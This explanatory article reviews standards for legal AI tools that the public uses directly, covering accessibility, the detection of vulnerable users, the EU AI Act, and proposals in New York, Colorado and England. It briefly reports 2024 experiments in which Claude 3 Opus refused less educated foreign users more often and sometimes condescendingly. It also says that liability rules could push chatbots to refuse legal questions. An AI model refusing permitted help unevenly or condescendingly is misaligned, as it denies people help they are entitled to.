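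Researchers who examined 234 documents found almost no standards written for legal AI that the public uses directly. Guidance made up 58% of the documents and binding regulation only 8%. Seventy-four contained nothing relevant to any of the study's 17 themes.

The detailed counts need some care. The researchers write in one place that accountability is well covered, and in another that it is among the most consistently ignored principles. They relied on summaries of some technical standards because the full texts were too expensive. They rank data protection among the best-developed themes and the identification of vulnerable users last, although each appears in about a third of the documents. The rankings differ because only about 10% of the documents have substantive guidance on vulnerable users.

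Most of the rules are written for cases where a lawyer uses the AI to help someone. Regulators in England and Wales oversee lawyers and law firms rather than products, and their guidance tells solicitors to check what AI writes. When a tenant uses a chatbot directly, only the tenant is there to check the answer. The law reserves only a few activities, such as conducting litigation and probate, for authorised people, so any company may advise a tenant about damp or a worker about sick pay. The Legal Ombudsman hears complaints only about authorised providers. Medicine has stricter rules, because makers of AI medical devices have to show that the devices are safe before selling them.

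Most of the people o-x.ai interviewed could not name a standard that applied to legal AI, so developers had worked out their own. One built a tool that stores no data and requires no login. Another designed a low-stimulation interface for neurodivergent users. Several kept to a single area of law so they could check the answers properly, but one admitted that no solicitor had formally reviewed its tool's output. Some companies would prefer to be regulated but are put off by the cost of rules designed for law firms. One company asked the Solicitors Regulation Authority to reduce its insurance requirement in line with the risk, and learned that the authority had never granted such a waiver.

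### Plain answers, but no help with the question

Most of the documents that cover accessibility focus on what the AI tells the user, recommending plain language, several levels of detail and pictures alongside text. According to o-x.ai, none of them explains how a legal tool should collect facts from people with low literacy, a cognitive disability or limited English. The American rule for courts relies on WCAG, but WCAG does not fill this gap because W3C wrote it for ordinary web pages.

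This omission matters because missing facts make legal answers worse, as the experiments with law students and simulated clients suggest. A chatbot could follow all the guidance on plain language and still give Marian, the invented tenant with low vision, a clear explanation of the wrong deadline. A standard for how tools collect facts from users might require them to accept speech and photographs of documents, ask one question at a time, allow "I don't know" as an answer, and repeat the facts back before giving advice. None of this is technically difficult, and a tester could check each item.

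### How a chatbot could find vulnerable users

The researchers consider identifying vulnerable users the weakest area. One developer told them that companies rely on users to declare that they are vulnerable, and called this "the worst possible mechanism for the most vulnerable users". Someone with early dementia may not know that anything is wrong, and someone ashamed of not reading well may hide it. Vulnerability also comes and goes, so a retired accountant who usually copes well may not take in a paragraph on the day an eviction notice arrives.

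A company could instead try to detect vulnerable users automatically, from spelling mistakes, repeated questions or mentions of benefits and illness. This means profiling people's health and finances at the moment they ask for help, often without their knowledge. It also produces many errors. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 users are vulnerable, and that a detector recognises 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everybody else. It flags

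0.8 × 150 + 0.1 × 850 = 205

people, of whom 85 (41%) are not vulnerable, and it misses 30 who are. Both kinds of error have a cost. The 30 get no extra help, and the 85 may get simplified answers that leave out something they needed.

A detector could also harm people it flags correctly. In the 2024 experiments with invented users, Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users more often, sometimes condescendingly, which contradicts o-x.ai's claim that AI tools treat all users identically. A detector would give a model another basis for treating people differently, and its makers would have to make sure that the different treatment was better.

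The researchers suggest adapting methods from medicine, where a doctor judges whether a patient can safely use an AI tool, and they call this feasible and a priority. But their review also points out that the method relies on a professional, who is absent when the public uses legal AI. This objection seems stronger than their case for adapting the method.

A general duty of care could avoid much of the problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority imposes one on financial firms, the Consumer Duty. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers in four areas but lets them decide how: products and services, price and value, understanding, and support. Under a similar duty, the company behind a legal tool could give everybody short answers, a plain statement of the deadline, and a phone number for a person who can help. Marian would get these without telling anybody about her eyesight,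 and users who didn't need them would lose a few seconds.

The company would still have to find out whether its tool works as well for disabled and older people as for others. It could pay volunteers to test the tool or survey users afterwards, without profiling each person during a conversation. Outcomes are hard to measure in law, though, because someone may only discover months later that the advice was bad. Some people will also need more than any standard design can offer, such as someone with advanced dementia who needs a person to take over. A duty of care would help them only if the company paid for that person or had an arrangement with a service that has room for new clients.

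Legal regulators in England and Wales cannot currently impose such a duty on a chatbot company, because they have no power over AI products from unregulated providers. Parliament would have to give that power to them or to another body.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law in the review that deals directly with vulnerable users of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as poverty. The ban applies only if the system is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

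A debt app that recognised desperate users and pressed them to sign away their homes for quick cash would probably break this rule. A legal chatbot that a blind tenant can't operate would not, since it doesn't exploit her disability. In most cases, a free tool with outdated law wouldn't break it either, because making errors is different from exploiting people. Those errors might still hurt poor people most, because they can't pay for something better.

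The ban therefore creates no duty to include anyone. A company could comply with it by turning away everyone over 70, although it might then break other laws. o-x.ai also points out that the Act has no method for recognising vulnerable people, and so assumes someone has already identified them.

Other parts of the Act do little to fill the gap. Companies must generally tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but this does not help anyone use it. The Act also requires "high-risk" systems to be accessible, and these include some AI used in the administration of justice. But the legislators had the courts' own use of AI in mind, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that gives a tenant legal information counts as high-risk.

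### New York: staff first, the public later

The New York State Bar Association, a voluntary organisation of lawyers, recommends that legal aid offices use AI for internal work, such as research and drafting, before offering it to clients. Its *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) also recommends that they write an AI policy and train their staff, and that tools for clients come with a way to reach a person, several languages and an offline alternative. The report draws on a survey that 206 of 715 legal services staff answered and a two-hour public hearing in May 2025. The committee behind it approved it that October.

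The committee's best argument for waiting is that people seldom have only a legal problem. A client who asks what time her case will be heard may also need childcare, transport or protection from a violent partner. An experienced worker will notice this from a simple question, while a chatbot will probably just tell her the time. The drawback of waiting is that many clients already ask ChatGPT, which has no connection to the office. Sateesh Nori, a legal technology adviser who spoke at the hearing, also wanted staff to have the tools first. But he thought tools for the public should follow, and that the rules on who may give legal advice had to change to allow this.

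For people without internet access, the committee advises that AI must never be the only way to get help and that offices should keep hotlines, clinics, paper forms and face-to-face support. It also advises offices to budget for devices and assistive technology, and to record whom their AI projects leave out, including people left out because of a disability.

On disability, the committee mostly quotes ten recommendations by another organisation, the New York City Bar Association. The City Bar calls for disabled people to take part at every stage of a tool's development, for accessible ways to complain, and for a human alternative that is as convenient, cheap and quick as the AI. It gives the example that a deaf person can find it harder to get a human captioner now that people take automatic captions for granted.

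The state association did not include the ten recommendations in its own list, and the human alternative would be very hard to provide. A chatbot answers in seconds, while in San Bernardino an estimated 15,000 calls a year to the legal aid hotline never get through. An alternative that was equally quick would need far more staff, and nobody has offered to pay for them. (The committee drafted its report with Microsoft Copilot, and the City Bar warns in it that generative AI often misrepresents disability.)

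The committee invited ten speakers to the hearing, all as specialists in law, courts or technology. None appeared as a client of legal aid, although the committee quotes the principle "Nothing About Us Without Us".

The New York State Bar Association's governing body adopted the report on 16 January 2026, according to *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* (Melnitsky, 2026). The report is now the association's policy, but legal aid offices don't have to follow it. The association's longest document on AI since then, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is addressed to lawyers. The governing body approved these 96-page guidelines in October, and they cover matters such as competence, confidentiality and fees.

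### Colorado: principles that an auditor can check

Colorado's chief justice set up a committee in September 2025 to write guidance on AI for lawyers, judges and the public, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Legal Technology Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee's subcommittee on people without lawyers produced a paper in February 2026, the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), and the full committee discussed it in March.

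The subcommittee insists that each principle correspond to an auditable design requirement. Because respect for equality is hard to check directly, an auditor can check whether a tool's makers have published separate error rates for English and Spanish speakers. For transparency, the subcommittee calls for plain-language warnings at the point where they matter instead of a long notice at the start. To help people make their own decisions, it wants tools to set out the options and their drawbacks rather than steer everybody towards a settlement.

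Several of its requirements would help with problems that appear throughout the evidence on legal AI:

- A tool should check that it has enough facts before it answers.
- It should mention rights and defences that the user did not know to ask about.
- When a question is beyond it, it should connect the user to a person. The subcommittee writes that "A disclaimer is not an effective referral."
- Courts and agencies should print details of trusted tools on eviction notices and debt letters.
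- Developers should test with low-income tenants, people with limited English and people with few digital skills before release.

The subcommittee thinks guidance writers should check whether each proposed requirement would work for the least advantaged user. It argues that a demanding verification procedure shuts out the people who most need the tool. Some of its requirements would fail the subcommittee's own test. It wants a notice at the start of each session that users cannot dismiss, which someone with a screen reader would have to get past every time. It also wants developers to delete identifying information after each session, but to keep a permanent record of what the tool told each user and follow what happened in court. A developer might do both by storing records under a code, but the paper does not explain how.

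A more serious fault is that the list of groups for whom developers must publish separate results omits disability and age. It includes race, language, income, housing type and immigration status. Elsewhere the subcommittee describes disability as one of the defining barriers for people without lawyers, yet as written, a tool that failed most blind users could pass the audit. Adding disability and age to the list would fix the written requirement.

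Doing it in practice would cost more. Suppose that a lawyer takes ten minutes to check a conversation. With the roughly 350 conversations per group needed to tell 70% correct answers from 60%, comparing two groups takes

2 × 350 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 117 hours.

At $100 an hour, one comparison would cost nearly $12,000, and the subcommittee wants regular audits on five characteristics. If only one user in ten is disabled, a random sample would need about 3,500 conversations, or 583 hours, to include 350 from disabled people. Developers could avoid most of those hours by recruiting disabled testers, and ordinary users would not have to reveal a disability.

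The table compares what the two sets of proposals offer each group.

| | New York State Bar Association | Colorado Judicial Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | Assistive technology, a record of who is left out, and the City Bar's ten recommendations as a quotation | Interfaces for people with low literacy or under stress, but no separate results for disabled users |
| People on low incomes | Devices, and help by phone, on paper or in person | Free tools that work on cheap phones and slow connections, with separate results by income |
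| Older adults | Nothing specific, though offline help would benefit many | Nothing specific, though libraries and community groups would help people who lack digital confidence |
| Who would pay | Each office from its own budget | Funding that developers and courts have yet to find |
| Status | Policy of a voluntary association | A subcommittee's outline for official guidance |

Neither proposal has a budget. In a written submission to the New York hearing, the legal technology company Paladin warned that legal aid offices with money for AI would pull ahead of the rest unless funders paid for shared tools. The Colorado subcommittee suggests exploring whether companies that run general-purpose chatbots should be liable for harm from wrong legal answers. Liability would make those companies pay for some of the damage, but it wouldn't fund legal AI tools in libraries.

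The Colorado guidance was due to the chief justice on 1 October 2026. In July the committee told each subcommittee to shorten its chapter by 20%, according to a timetable from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026), so some of the requirements may have been cut. Guidance would also not bind the companies whose chatbots most people use.

### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid people without a licence to practise law, and the ban usually covers advice about a person's specific case. Colorado made unlicensed practice a crime in 1905, according to *Can Robot Lawyers Close the Access to Justice Gap* in Colorado Lawyer. Lawyers defend these rules as protection for clients. A licensed lawyer must be competent and keep clients' information confidential, and can lose the licence for failing at either. A poor tenant who gets bad advice from an unlicensed adviser may lose her home before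 she finds out the advice was wrong, and can seldom afford to sue.

Critics argue that the rules deny poor people the only help they can get. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from IAALS, a Denver research institute that works on reform of the legal system, makes this case and describes the rules as vague and inconsistent. A developer can't be sure where legal information ends and advice begins. "Tenants must answer within five days" is information. "Your answer is due on Friday, and you should mention the broken heating" is probably advice, and it is what a tenant like Marian needs. A cautious court or charity will give only the information, while ChatGPT will usually give the advice too, so the rules may hold back the organisations most likely to check their answers.

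Glesner Fines argues that regulators will find it extremely hard to stop people using generative AI for legal help, whatever the rules are. She wants lawyers and technologists to combine it with document programs that experts have checked, and wants the rules relaxed so that non-lawyers can help people use the result. For older and disabled people, that last change could matter most. A librarian or care worker could then help Marian fill in her answer without having to worry about unlicensed practice of law.

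Colorado has gone some way towards this without changing its rules. In September 2025 the state's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces them, adopted what ABA Journal calls a "first-of-its-kind" policy of giving low priority to cases against developers of legal-help tools. The policy is a pilot and guarantees developers nothing. The office's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026) repeated that companies offering such services might be breaking the law, and that the office considers harm to consumers when it decides whether to act. In March 2026 the courts' committee discussed changing the rules themselves, and one member remarked that making no decision would itself be a decision, according to minutes from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026).

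The New York State Bar Association's committee is more cautious. It accepts that the rules may block useful tools, but it wants lawyers to first understand how the rules protect consumers, and to proceed through discussion and small steps.

A New York bill, S7263, would instead forbid chatbots to give substantive answers that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave them, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Users could sue for their losses, and a notice that the chatbot is not human would be no defence. By 4 March 2026 the bill had reached its third reading in the state Senate, according to the law firm Dechert (2026), and still needed approval from both houses and the governor.

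The right to sue would give users some of the redress that the Legal Services Board found missing in England and Wales, where the public regards redress as a condition of accepting legal AI. But a company's cheapest way to avoid lawsuits is to make its chatbot refuse legal questions, which would matter most to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Oddly, the bill would also probably make a charity that offered a chatbot liable for its answers, but not the AI company that licensed the underlying technology to it. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that chatbots posing as lawyers are a problem, but argues that the bill extends far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess what is lawful.

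A pending case in Illinois raises the same issue under old law. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI over legal work that ChatGPT allegedly did for Graciela Dela Torre. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's account. Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She then allegedly turned to ChatGPT.

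If this account is right, she gave up a lawyer's sound advice for a chatbot's, which supports the case for protection. But the party invoking the rule is her opponent, and insurers, landlords and debt collectors have an interest in limiting the help that people without lawyers can get, whether or not that help is good. The case may not settle the question. Kalish notes that Nippon is relying on a nineteenth-century statute written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law that bars corporations from practising law seems to fit better.

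England and Wales have no general ban on non-lawyers giving legal advice. Companies there offer tools for parking fines, debts, employment disputes and special educational needs, and people who use them directly are often not protected by insurance or an ombudsman. Lifting the American ban without replacing it would probably have a similar result. A compromise would let non-lawyers offer legal AI on condition that they test it, insure it and answer complaints. Charities would have to be able to afford to meet these conditions, or only large companies could offer help.

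Regulators can find out what such conditions cost by testing them. The Legal Services Board has joined the British government's AI Growth Lab, which will let companies test legal AI on real users under supervision before it goes on sale. Regulators could require companies to recruit some testers through advice centres, disability organisations and the post, so that the tests include people who are rarely online.
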